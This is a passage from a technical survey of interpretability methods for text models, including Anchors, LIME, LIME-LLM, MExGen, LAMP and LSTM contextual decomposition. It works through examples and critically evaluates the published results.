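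The prediction is most accurate when the model is unsure. For a logistic model on Yelp reviews, the similarity between the anchor and the predicted words was 0.35 over all positive reviews, but 0.80 over those that the model gave a probability below 0.75. When a model is very confident, deleting half of the review rarely changes its classification, so many one-word rules pass and the official code picks among them roughly at random.

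Lopardo and colleagues also tested neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, again with TF-IDF inputs. They used the derivative of the network's output with respect to each word's TF-IDF value in place of a coefficient. These derivatives, weighted by rarity, predicted the anchors about as well as the coefficients had for logistic models, with similarities between 0.45 and 0.76 over all positive reviews. Someone with access to such a network could compute the derivatives and skip most of the search.

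In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, Lopardo and colleagues ran Anchors on the transformers RoBERTa and DistilBERT. With RoBERTa, repeated runs on the same restaurant review produced anchors with an average similarity of 0.85, but this fell to 0.64 on the much longer film reviews from IMDb. With DistilBERT on IMDb, deleting the anchor from a review lowered the model's confidence by only 0.003 on average.

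### A word that vanishes when the writer repeats it

Lopardo and colleagues also found that Anchors behaves strangely on a classifier that returns positive only if a review contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. But if a review contains "good" once and "very" $m$ times, the rule "good" keeps only "good" fixed, and the output stays positive whenever at least one "very" remains. This happens with probability $1-2^{-m}$.

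| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of the rule "good" | Shortest rule that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | "very" and "good" |
| 2 | 0.75 | "very" and "good" |
| 3 | 0.875 | "very" and "good" |
| 4 | 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375 | "very" and "good" |
| 5 | 1 − 1/32 ≈ 0.969 | "good" |

With the fifth "very", the rule "good" passes the 0.95 threshold and "very" disappears from the explanation, although the classifier still depends on the word as much as before. In 100 runs of the official code, "very" usually disappeared at the fifth occurrence, as predicted. The number five comes only from the threshold, and at 0.99 it would be seven.

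This happens because so few of the altered copies in this review's neighbourhood lack the word "very" entirely that "good" is almost always enough for a positive prediction. Outside the neighbourhood, the rule fails badly, because every new review that contains "good" but not "very" gets a negative prediction. LIME avoids the problem by deleting all occurrences of a word together. If Anchors did the same, the precision of "good" would be 0.5 however often the reviewer wrote "very".

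A precision of 0.97 describes altered copies of one text, and those copies share that text's repetitions. It therefore doesn't mean that the rule will be right for 97% of the real reviews it applies to.

### Enough but not necessary

For the review classifier and a review that contains "good", "not" and "bad" once each, we can calculate the precision of every relevant rule.

| Words the rule keeps | Precision |
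|---|---|
| "good" | 1 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 |
| only "not" or only "bad" | 0.75 |
| only words the classifier ignores | 0.625 |

Two rules here have perfect precision, and "good" is the shorter one. Lopardo and colleagues proved that when all three words are present, the exhaustive search always returns "good" alone for this classifier, leaving out "not" and "bad". Lopardo and Garreau ran Anchors on this classifier and on one that checks only for "good", and got the same explanation for both.

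The rule means that if "good" stays in the review, the output will stay positive whatever happens to the other words. For this classifier, that is true of every text. The rule doesn't mean that "good" is necessary, or that a review without it will be negative. With "good" deleted, this review is still positive because of "not" and "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues state that when a text lacks some of the anchor's words, the user doesn't know what the model will do.

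Repetition can also put irrelevant words in the explanation. If "good" occurs four times in the review, and "not" and "bad" once each, the classifier returns positive for 95.3% of altered texts even when the rule protects none of the three words. The rule "the" would then be precise enough to pass. The exhaustive search would still choose "good", which has a precision of 1, but the official code does not always choose the most precise of the short rules.

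### Are these the most important words?

Lopardo and Garreau compared LIME and Anchors on logistic models, where each word's true contribution to the output is known. When a review's anchor had three words, for example, they compared both the anchor and LIME's top three words with the three words that contributed most. The table gives each method's average Jaccard similarity to the words that contributed most and its average time per review.

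| Dataset | LIME | Anchors | LIME, seconds | Anchors, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 3.83 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 33.87 |

Anchors did badly at ranking words in this test, but it was designed to find a short set of words that is enough, and Lopardo and Garreau note that these need not be the most important ones. The test also suits LIME particularly well, because a logistic model adds up word contributions in much the same way as LIME does. Ribeiro and colleagues used a different standard, judging anchors mainly by whether they helped people predict the model's output on new inputs.

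I think this reply is right about what the scores measure, but it doesn't rescue every anchor.

A long review with thirty mildly positive words is still classified as positive after losing half of them, so almost any single word, even a neutral one, is enough for a rule. The user sees one such word and cannot tell that dozens of others would have worked equally well.

Predictions that the model barely favored cause the opposite problem. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that predicted, with probability 0.57, that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to the person's record altered the prediction, so the anchor needed nine of the record's twelve facts. They acknowledge that LIME's scores may be more useful in such a case. The length of an anchor thus depends heavily on how confident the model is, and a one-word anchor doesn't show that the model relies on one word.

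### Fitting a decision tree instead

LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues proposed in 2018, works like LIME but fits a decision tree instead of a weighted sum. Lopardo and colleagues describe its explanation as the list of conditions that the input satisfies along its path through the tree.

A decision tree can reproduce the review classifier exactly. It might first check for "good" and return positive if the word is present. If not, it would check for "not" and then for "bad". A review with all three words is classified at the first check, so its explanation is "contains 'good'". The other branches show what happens without "good", which an anchor does not.

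However, the explanation depends on the order of the tree's checks. An equally accurate tree could start with "not" and "bad", and the explanation for the same review would then be "contains 'not' and 'bad'". For a review with "not" and "bad" but no "good", the first tree's explanation would include the absence of "good" as a condition, although the classifier would return positive either way. A fitted tree also only approximates a real network, and fitting it does not guarantee that a particular path has a precision of 0.95.

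### Proving that the words are enough

Anchors estimates precision from samples, so a rule that passes every test may still have exceptions. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) use proof instead of sampling to search for the smallest set of words that guarantees the prediction under every permitted change to the other words. A solver, a program that analyzes the network's equations, either proves that no permitted change can alter the prediction or returns a counterexample.

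One of their two algorithms uses the counterexamples to narrow the search. Suppose the permitted changes are deletions and the text is the long review with "good", "not" and "bad". Deleting "good" and "not" makes the output negative, so any sufficient set must contain at least one of those two words. Deleting "good" and "bad" also makes it negative, so the set must contain at least one of those words too. The smallest set that meets both conditions is "good" alone. The solver then proves that no deletion of other words can change the output, which ends the search.

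For neural networks, La Malfa and colleagues allow words to be replaced instead of deleted. A word's vector may move anywhere inside the smallest box that contains the $k$ word vectors closest to its original position. Without such a limit, any word could become anything, and the only sufficient set would often be the whole text.

The method can also show that some words are unavoidable in any sufficient explanation. La Malfa and colleagues forbade the solver from using people's names in certain film reviews and found that no sufficient set existed without one, although a name should not decide whether a review is positive. An anchor cannot establish this, because finding one sufficient set that includes a name doesn't rule out others that don't.

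La Malfa and colleagues then tested whether anchors were provably sufficient. For fully connected networks, the anchors had an average precision of 0.996 on film-review sentences and 0.975 on tweets, but only 12.5% and 7.5% of them were provably sufficient. For convolutional networks, which process short stretches of text, only 0% and 5.4% were. The researchers had expected higher percentages because the boxes were small compared with the range of replacements that Anchors itself samples.

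An anchor with a precision of 0.99 can still fail the proof, because it allows one exception in a hundred and a single exception defeats a proof. The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word, so a rule can fail even if no real replacement would change the output. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors was never meant to give such guarantees, and they suggest using their method to find the fewest extra words that would make an anchor provably sufficient.

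The main obstacle is computing time. The networks tested had at most about 20,000 parameters, the word vectors had five numbers each, and the texts had at most 100 words. In one set of tests, where each word vector could move a fixed distance in any direction, the faster algorithm averaged 8 seconds at the smallest distance and 42 minutes at a distance ten times larger. Without the speed-ups, some searches hit the two-hour limit even on texts of a few words.

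A search can save time by accepting a minimal set, one from which no feature can be dropped, even though it may not be the smallest. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a procedure that starts with the whole input and tries to drop one feature at a time, keeping a feature only if the verifier finds that the rest would not be sufficient without it. This needs roughly one query per word, but the result depends on the order in which the procedure tries the features. If it tries to drop "good" first from the long review, it succeeds, because "not" and "bad" are still there. It then cannot drop either of those and ends with "not" and "bad" instead of "good" alone.

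*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of queries much further, so that it grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Its method is for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, so each query involves only a small part of the network. According to the paper, verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so for a large language model, estimating precision by sampling is still the practical option.

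## Local approximations in the age of large language models

LIME and Anchors both explain a classifier by altering a text and recording the effect on the output. Large language models have changed this procedure in two ways. A language model can now write the altered texts, so that they read like real sentences. The model being explained is also now often a language model, which returns a paragraph instead of a probability and may cost money for each query.

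### Deleting, paraphrasing and refilling

Deleting two words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad". This text is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier still returns a probability for it, but that probability may be a poor guide to how it treats real reviews. The problem is worst for a classifier that judges grammar, because nearly every altered copy is ungrammatical, whichever word is missing.

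A language model can avoid broken text by rewriting the whole sentence. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) build the neighbourhood with a language model, and their method also returns the edits that most influence the classifier's decision. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that LLiMe paraphrases freely, so a single rewrite can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once.

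The review classifier shows why this is a problem for a regression. Suppose the review is "The food was good, not bad at all" and the paraphrase is "Great food, no complaints". The output turns negative because the classifier has no rule for "great". But "good", "not" and "bad" disappeared together, so the paraphrase doesn't show which of them mattered. If they disappear together in every paraphrase, the regression determines only the sum of their three scores. Scores of 1, 0 and 0 fit the data as well as 0, 0.5 and 0.5. LIME would give each word a score of one third, but only because its ridge penalty favors equal scores. Real paraphrases vary more, but words that usually change together still get unreliable scores.

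LIME-LLM controls the generated texts more closely. It first picks which words to mask, then prompts a language model for exactly one text that refills the masked slots and keeps all other words verbatim. It instructs the language model to choose words that preserve the predicted label in half of the texts, and words that push the prediction towards a different label in the other half. Language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when they should write "great", so the prompt forbids synonyms of important masked words. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, with weights that combine shared words and similarity of meaning.

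LIME compares a word with its absence, while LIME-LLM compares it with whatever the language model wrote in its place. This can also produce misleading scores. If the language model replaces "tasty" with "good", the review classifier returns positive even though the original "good" is gone, and the fitted sum will give "good" too little weight. The scores therefore depend on the choice of language model as well as the bandwidth.

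### A test against human marks

Mihaila and colleagues tested their method on 150 texts, 50 each from the datasets SST-2 (sentiment in film reviews), HateXplain (toxic posts) and CoLA (grammatical and ungrammatical sentences). The classifiers were BERT models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 altered texts for each explanation.

The evaluation compared each method's word scores with the words that people had marked as the reason for the label. It used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen marked word gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores give an average of 0.5. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods compared, computes word scores from the network's gradients, which the other methods don't need.

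| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three datasets, but it beat Integrated Gradients by only 0.016 on the 50 sentences tested from SST-2. When GPT-4.1 wrote the altered texts instead of Claude, LIME-LLM's score on SST-2 fell to 0.578, well below Integrated Gradients. The comparison with LLiMe on HateXplain means little, because LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

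LIME's 0.255 on CoLA is the strangest result in the table. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, better than any listed method, so its scores contain plenty of information with the wrong sign. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the result to broken sentences providing no signal about grammar, but no signal would give a score near 0.5. One possible cause is that deleting a word the sentence needs makes the sentence even less grammatical. LIME would then count that word as evidence against the label "unacceptable", even if people had marked it as the site of the error.

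These results measure plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as improved fidelity. ROC-AUC here compares the scores with annotators' marks, not with the classifier's behaviour. The test included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, which makes it more likely that the classifier and the annotators relied on the same words but doesn't establish it.

The design may also favour LIME-LLM, because the method tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and people usually mark these words too. The origin of the marks is also unclear. Mihaila and colleagues state in one place that two annotators labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences independently, and in another that the annotators verified marks generated by a language model. If the second account is right, a Claude model probably helped to produce both the explanations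 and the marks used to score them.

Refilled texts still remove a defect of LIME, and they need only one call to the language model per explanation, or 150 in total, compared with 3,550 for LLiMe. But 20 altered texts are very few for a regression. A 20-word sentence has as many scores to estimate as there are samples, so the result must depend heavily on which words the method masked.

### Choosing a number for a generated answer

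LIME fits its sum to a number, such as a classifier's output. A language model that summarises a news article returns text, so someone has to choose a number for the explanation to approximate. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) compares several choices. Its method, MExGen, explains a model's summaries of a document, or answers based on one, by scoring the parts of that document.

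If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen keeps the original answer fixed and computes how likely the model would be to write it after reading an altered document. For an original answer $y$ of $\ell$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and an altered document $x$, the number is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Suppose a model that sees the full document gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The average log-probability is −0.16. If deleting one sentence lowers the first probability to 0.3, the average falls to −0.71, and the difference of 0.55 measures how much the answer depended on that sentence. With a one-token answer, the formula reduces to the log-probability of a label, as in ordinary classification.

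Many commercial models return only text. For these models, MExGen generates a new answer from the altered document and measures how similar it is to the original answer. In one illustration, the document is a short biography of Beyoncé and the question is where she was born. The model originally answers that she was born and raised in Houston. When the sentence about Houston is removed, it answers that the information isn't in the document, and the similarity is 0.01. When only "and raised" is removed, it answers that she was born in Houston, and the similarity is 0.4.

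These numbers can rank the importance of the document's parts differently. The original answer can become much less likely but still be the one the model writes, so its log-probability falls while the similarity stays at its maximum. For a small summarising model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that rankings based on log-probability correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on five measures of similarity. The rankings based on similarity correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95.

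The researchers recommend log-probability when it is available, because it gave good results whichever measure they used to judge the explanations. However, of the 88 machine-learning practitioners they showed explanations to, 57% thought a similarity measure explained the summary better, and 35% chose log-probability. The researchers acknowledge that this is evidence about what looks convincing, so I would give it no weight in choosing between the two.

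Averaging over the whole answer can also hide the explanation for a single word. A reader may want to know why the model wrote "Houston", but that word can get lost among many predictable ones. PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts, gives separate scores for each output token, but the reader then has to choose which tokens to examine and read a different explanation for each.

Deletion damages prompts just as it damages reviews, and probabilities offer another way around this. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over everything that could have stood in a token's place. If $r$ is the response, $p$ the prompt and $p_{i\to v}$ the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$, the score of token $i$ is

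$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v P(r\mid p_{i\to v})\,P(v\mid \text{rest of the prompt})}$$

The sum covers the model's whole vocabulary and gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns a higher probability in that position. A large score means the response depends on this particular token, not just on having any sensible token there. The method needs the model's probabilities, so it doesn't work through an interface that returns only text.

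### Sentences and phrases instead of words

Scoring every word in a 600-word news article takes a lot of computation and produces a list that is hard to read. MExGen therefore starts with larger units, such as sentences, and deletes each one as a whole. It then splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, keeps the other sentences whole, and scores the document again.

Scoring sentences first and then splitting only the highest-scoring ones into words takes far fewer queries than scoring every word. At ten queries per unit, scoring each word of a 600-word article takes 6,000 queries. If the article has 30 sentences of 20 words, scoring the sentences takes 300. Splitting the top three into words leaves 27 sentences and 60 words, which take another 870, for a total of 1,170.

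Ten queries per unit is far fewer than LIME normally uses. MExGen's version of LIME, C-LIME, makes this workable by deleting only a few units at a time, so that the altered documents stay close to the original. Deleting too few units at a time has the same drawback as a very narrow kernel in LIME. If two sentences each contain the answer to a question, deleting either one alone may change nothing, and MExGen might never split either of them.

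Monteiro Paes and colleagues judged the explanations by deleting the highest-ranked units and measuring how much the output changed, though this test has its own problem because deletion damages the text. MExGen's methods beat PartitionSHAP on seven of eight model-dataset pairs. For Llama-3-8B answering questions about short passages, C-LIME scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP 38.5.

Deleting one unit at a time, without regression, came within 2.5 points of the best MExGen method on every pairing. This suggests that sensible units and small changes account for most of the advantage. The test covers deletions of up to a fifth of the text, which probably favors methods that stay close to the original.

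The right unit of text also depends on what the reader wants to know. *CafGa* (Boyle, 2025) lets users choose how to group words, and participants in a user study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from PartitionSHAP or MExGen.

### Explaining an expensive model with a cheap one

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, calculate that explaining just 50 texts with 1,000 queries each would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. Someone who wants explanations to help shorten a prompt could easily spend more on them than the shorter prompt would save.

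Their solution relies on language models often behaving alike. They run LIME or Kernel SHAP on a small, cheap model and use the result to explain the expensive one. Before doing this for a new task, they check on up to 50 texts that the cheap model's explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of those computed from the expensive model. Then, for each text, they check that both models give the same answer. If the answers differ, they compute the explanation from the expensive model instead.

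This cut the cost for GPT-4o by an average of 90.5%. The saving was smaller on multiple-choice questions, where even the best cheap model cut the cost only about fivefold.

The claimed "over 90% fidelity" of these explanations is relative to the fidelity of the expensive model's own explanations, which are also imperfect. On short film-review sentences, a sum fitted to GPT-4o matched GPT-4o's answers on 91.7% of altered texts, and a sum fitted to the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B matched them on 89.6%. On full-length film reviews, the figures were 78.4% and 70.9%. The second figure is about 90% of the first, but the sum fitted to Qwen still failed to match GPT-4o's answers on nearly three in ten altered reviews.

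Agreement on the original text is also a weak check. Suppose the expensive model is the review classifier and the cheap one looks only for "good". Both label the long review positive, so the text passes. But the explanation borrowed from the cheap model attributes the result only to "good" and leaves out "not" and "bad". The preliminary test would catch this only if such differences were common enough to lower the average. Borrowed explanations are therefore least reliable for finding quirks unique to the expensive model, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

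Borrowed scores work well for more routine purposes. Liu and colleagues used them to decide which worked examples to drop from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. On school maths problems, they could drop 35.5% of the examples, compared with 37.2% using GPT-4o's own scores and 25.3% when dropping examples at random. This task only requires ranking the examples roughly correctly.

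Another way to save queries is to fit one approximation to a whole dataset instead of a new one to each text. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) do this in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* by training a simple model to imitate a language model's labels. The simple model compares each sentence with a set of typical sentences, such as praise for a clean hotel room, and adds up the results. Training on as few as 128 texts gave nearly the best performance. The simple model agreed with the language models on 89.6% of texts on average, but on the rest its explanations support a label that the language model did not assign.

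### Fitting a sum to a model's stated reasons

A language model can also explain its own answers. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to rank the parts of a news article by their importance to its summary, the rankings did worse than C-LIME's in the deletion test, by 10.5 to 12.7 on one dataset and 13.5 to 14.1 on another. The test does not measure whether such self-explanations help people predict a model's behaviour.

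In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) use a model's stated reasons as the inputs to a local approximation. They ask the model to classify a text, report a probability, and list and weight the factors behind its answer, such as the acting and the plot for a film review. They repeat this ten times and have the model condense the resulting 50 factors into five.

They then change the weights slightly at random, send them back to the language model with the same text and factors, and ask for a new probability. After 50 queries, they fit a linear model that predicts the reported probability from the weights. The neighbourhood therefore consists of altered weights instead of altered texts. The method uses only the probabilities that the language model writes in its answers, so it needs no access to the internal ones.

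Chen and colleagues also propose a formula for the size of the neighbourhood, which LIME leaves to the user. If $\delta$ is the largest permitted change in the weights, they estimate the error of the linear fit as

$$\frac{\lVert H\rVert^2\delta^4}{36}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^d}$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the model's response curves, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in its answers, $n$ is the number of queries and $d$ is the number of factors. The first term grows with the size of the neighbourhood and the second shrinks, which is the same trade-off that LIME's bandwidth involves. The best compromise is

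$$\delta^*=\left(\frac{9d\sigma^2}{n\lVert H\rVert^2}\right)^{1/(4+d)}$$

Discarding samples beyond this distance improved the fit for all four models on all three datasets.

The fits were fairly loose. $R^2$, the share of the variation in reported probabilities that the linear model explains, ranged from 0.16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on hateful text to 0.42 for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to confident answers. When an answer is almost certain, small changes in the weights barely change the reported probability, which leaves little variation for the linear model to explain. In line with this, GPT-4.1-mini's $R^2$ on film reviews was 0.59 for uncertain answers and 0.39 for confident ones.

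In a harder test, a language model rewrote each text to put more or less emphasis on certain factors. The model under study then produced a probability and a new set of weights for the rewritten version, and the linear model predicted the probability from the weights. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, LAMP's average squared error was 0.030, compared with 0.026 for SHAP, 0.361 for LIME and 0.173 for always guessing 0.5. LAMP had a lower error than SHAP in ten of the twelve pairings of model and dataset.

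LIME's very poor result came from a comparison that put it at a disadvantage. It had only 50 altered texts, so for any review longer than 50 words it had to estimate more scores than it had samples. LAMP had five factors to fit, and it also received new weights from the model for each rewritten text.

Three gastroenterologists also used 13 case files to judge whether the factors pushed diagnoses in the direction they would expect. Their agreement with LAMP's results was 0.697 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.461 for Mistral Large, compared with 0.635 among themselves. These scores again measure plausibility, since a model can list medically sensible factors without having used them.

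Chen and colleagues measure whether a model's stated weights and stated probabilities move together. They say they are not judging whether the stated reasons are faithful. If a model reports a higher probability when the prompt gives the acting more weight, it may simply be responding to the number in the prompt. Its answers would then be consistent with its reasons, but that wouldn't show that the acting affected its original answer.

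## Extracting rules from the network's internal computation

Someone who has the model's weights can explain a prediction without altering the text, by following a single run through the network and working out how much of the final score came from each word. The method has to fit the network's design. Murdoch and Szlam built theirs for LSTMs, and the methods for transformers look quite different.

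### One factor per word

Besides the hidden state $h_t$, an LSTM carries a second running vector from word to word. This is the cell state $c_t$, the network's longer-term memory, from which it computes the hidden state. At each word, the network updates both:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new material $\tilde c_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory to pass to the hidden state. All three depend on the current word and the previous hidden state, so the same word can have different effects in different sentences.

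After the last word, class $i$ has the score $W_ih_T$, and softmax begins by computing $e^{W_ih_T}$. Murdoch and Szlam showed that this number splits exactly into one factor per word. The memory starts at zero, so the final value of $\tanh(c_T)$ is the sum of the changes at each word, and the exponential turns that sum into a product:

$$e^{W_ih_T}=\prod_{j=1}^{T}\beta_{i,j},\qquad \beta_{i,j}=\exp\Big(W_i\big(o_T\odot(\tanh c_j-\tanh c_{j-1})\big)\Big)$$

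A factor above 1 raises the score for the class, and a factor below 1 lowers it. With two classes, a word multiplies the odds of a positive label by its factor for "positive" divided by its factor for "negative".

These factors can mislead because a word gets credit for whatever it wrote into the memory, even if the network erased it soon afterwards. Suppose the memory is a single number, and the class weight and output gate are both 1. The first word writes 1 into the memory. At the second word the network writes nothing, but the forget gate is 0.1, so the final memory is 0.1 and $e^{W_ih_T}$ is about 1.10. The formula gives the first word a factor of 2.14 and the second a factor of 0.52. Both words look important, although together they barely change the score.

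Murdoch and Szlam's second version counts only what survives. Whatever word $j$ wrote has to pass through every later forget gate, so its contribution to the final memory is

$$e_{j,T}=\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T}f_k\Big)\odot i_j\odot\tilde c_j$$

These contributions add up to $c_T$. Adding them one word at a time, and recording how much each changes the tanh, gives a new set of factors:

$$\gamma_{i,j}=\exp\Big(W_i\big(o_T\odot(\tanh\textstyle\sum_{k\le j}e_{k,T}-\tanh\sum_{k<j}e_{k,T})\big)\Big)$$

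In the example, the surviving contributions are 0.1 and 0, and the factors are 1.10 and 1. The second version also gives cleaner results on real texts. When the LSTM was used to identify who starred in the film *West Is West* from an encyclopedia article, the second version highlighted "it stars" and the actor's name and gave most other words a factor of 1. The first version's factors varied widely from word to word.

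Both sets of factors multiply to exactly the same number, so exactness is no reason to prefer either one. The second version also gives words no credit for changing the gates, which may be much of the effect of words like "not" and "but". In the example, the second word erased nearly everything the first had stored, yet its factor of 1 makes it look irrelevant.

### From factors to a list of phrases

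Word factors describe one text at a time. To get rules that apply to any text, Murdoch and Szlam searched for phrases that push the LSTM towards the same class wherever they occur. At each occurrence of a phrase, they multiplied the factors of its words. They then averaged these products over all occurrences and divided one class's average by the other's:

$$S_1=\frac{\text{average product of the phrase's factors for class 1}}{\text{average product of the phrase's factors for class 2}}$$

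Suppose a phrase occurs twice, with products of 4 and 2 for "positive" and 0.5 and 1.5 for "negative". The averages are 3 and 1, so the phrase scores 3 for "positive" and the inverse, 1/3, for "negative", and it is listed as positive.

There are too many possible phrases to score them all, so Murdoch and Szlam first collected candidates, keeping only runs of consecutive words in which every word had a factor above 1.1 for some class. They scored these candidates, which were one to five words long, and sorted them. The sorted list classifies a text by the first phrase in the list that matches.

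In *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, Murdoch (2019) reports the accuracy of lists built from each kind of factor and of a list built from gradients, which measure how sensitive the network's error is to small changes in a word's vector. The texts were Yelp reviews and single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews.

| Classifier | Yelp | SST |
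|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 87.3% |
| Phrases from the second version (after forgetting) | 86.5% | 76.2% |
| Phrases from the first version | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Phrases from gradients | 65.0% | 68.0% |

Accounting for forgetting helped on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words, which leaves many steps for forgetting to occur. On SST, the simpler version, which ignores forgetting, classified about 22 more of the 1,821 test sentences correctly, although Murdoch and Szlam describe the version that accounts for it as equal or better on both datasets. Naive Bayes, a basic classifier that learns from word counts and does not use the LSTM, beat the phrase lists on SST with 82.6%.

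The method also works for answering questions. WikiMovies pairs more than 100,000 questions about films with encyclopedia articles, and the LSTM evaluates each name in an article as a possible answer. Here the rules are phrases that end in a name, such as "written by" followed by any name. The LSTM answered 80.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 74.3% for phrases from the second version of the method, 69.4% for the first version and 57.4% for gradients. The second version's lead over the first version and gradients was much larger for some kinds of question. On questions about a film's genre, the LSTM scored 72%, the second version 65%, the first version 42% and gradients 21%.

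All these figures measure how often the list gives the true answer. Murdoch and Szlam did not report its fidelity, which is how often it gives the LSTM's answer, but the accuracies set limits on it. On Yelp, the LSTM is wrong on 4.7% of reviews and the best list on 13.5%, so they agree on between 81.8% of reviews, if they are never wrong together, and 91.2%, if the list is wrong wherever the LSTM is. On SST, the same reasoning gives a range from 63.5% to 88.9% for the second version's list.

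On WikiMovies, the list and the LSTM can disagree even more, because both can be wrong and still give different answers. Murdoch and Szlam write that their list approximates the LSTM on this dataset with less than 6% error, but that figure is the difference between the two accuracies. The list and the LSTM could give different answers to as many as 45.6% of the questions.

Some of the disagreements arise because the list stops at the first phrase it matches and ignores the rest of the sentence. Murdoch and Szlam show SST sentences that the LSTM labelled correctly and the list did not. The list matched "gets the job done" and returned "positive" for a review that goes on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". It matched "is a great" in a sentence about a great subject that Hollywood had squandered. It also matched "mess" and returned "negative" for a film that the reviewer called a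 gorgeous, mind-blowing mess. The phrases are sensible, but the LSTM's answer evidently depended on more of the sentence than the matched phrase.

### Phrases in context, and negation

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tackled this problem with a method called contextual decomposition. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits every hidden state and cell state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves other words. The class scores then split in the same way:

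$$Wh_T=Wh_T^{\text{phrase}}+Wh_T^{\text{rest}}$$

The first term is the phrase's score. The difficult part is keeping the two apart when the network multiplies a gate by new material. Suppose the gate's value is $a+b$, where $a$ comes from the phrase and $b$ from other words, and the new material is likewise $c+d$. Their product is

$$(a+b)(c+d)=ac+ad+bc+bd$$

Only $ac$ counts towards the phrase. The other three terms all involve other words, so they count towards the rest. If the phrase is "bad" and an earlier "not" closes the gate, the effect of "not" is in the cross term $bc$ and does not change the score for "bad".

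The network passes a gate's inputs through a curved function, so the gate's value is not really a sum of them. Murdoch and colleagues split the function's output among the inputs as Shapley values do, by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added. This takes little computation with at most four inputs. For two inputs of 1 each, the output is tanh(2), or about 0.96. A fixed order would credit the first input with 0.76 and the second with 0.20, while the average over both orders credits each with 0.48.

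The paper's main example is the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a Yelp review. The four earlier methods in its comparison all scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

For a larger test, they used SST's sentiment labels for phrases within sentences. They selected reviews in which a phrase making up one to two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole, then measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones. A result of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the positive phrases showed no tendency to score higher than the negative ones.

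| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradients | 0.61 |
| Blanking out one word at a time | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 |
| Murdoch and Szlam's word factors | 0 |

The zero is striking because negative phrases tended to get higher scores than positive ones. But the test checks whether scores match the dataset's labels, and a score that fails it can still correctly describe a word's effect in its sentence. For example, a negative score for "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" may well be correct, because "used to be my" is hardly a complaint without it, so adding the word could make the LSTM's output more negative. Contextual decomposition instead estimates what a phrase contributes on its own, so a user has to know which of these effects a score describes.

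The evidence on negation is more informative about the LSTM itself. Murdoch and colleagues measured the effect of combining a negation word with the phrase it negates by subtracting their separate scores from the score of the whole negated phrase. The same subtraction works on the review classifier, which outputs 1 for "not bad" but 0 for "not" or "bad" alone, so the combination accounts for the whole effect. LIME's score of 0.2 for each word does not show this.

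They did this for short negated phrases throughout the SST training set. Phrases like "isn't a bad film" had clearly different scores from phrases like "isn't very interesting", and both groups' scores were near the extremes of all the interactions they measured. The LSTM had therefore learned to treat negation as an interaction between words, beyond the sum of their separate effects.

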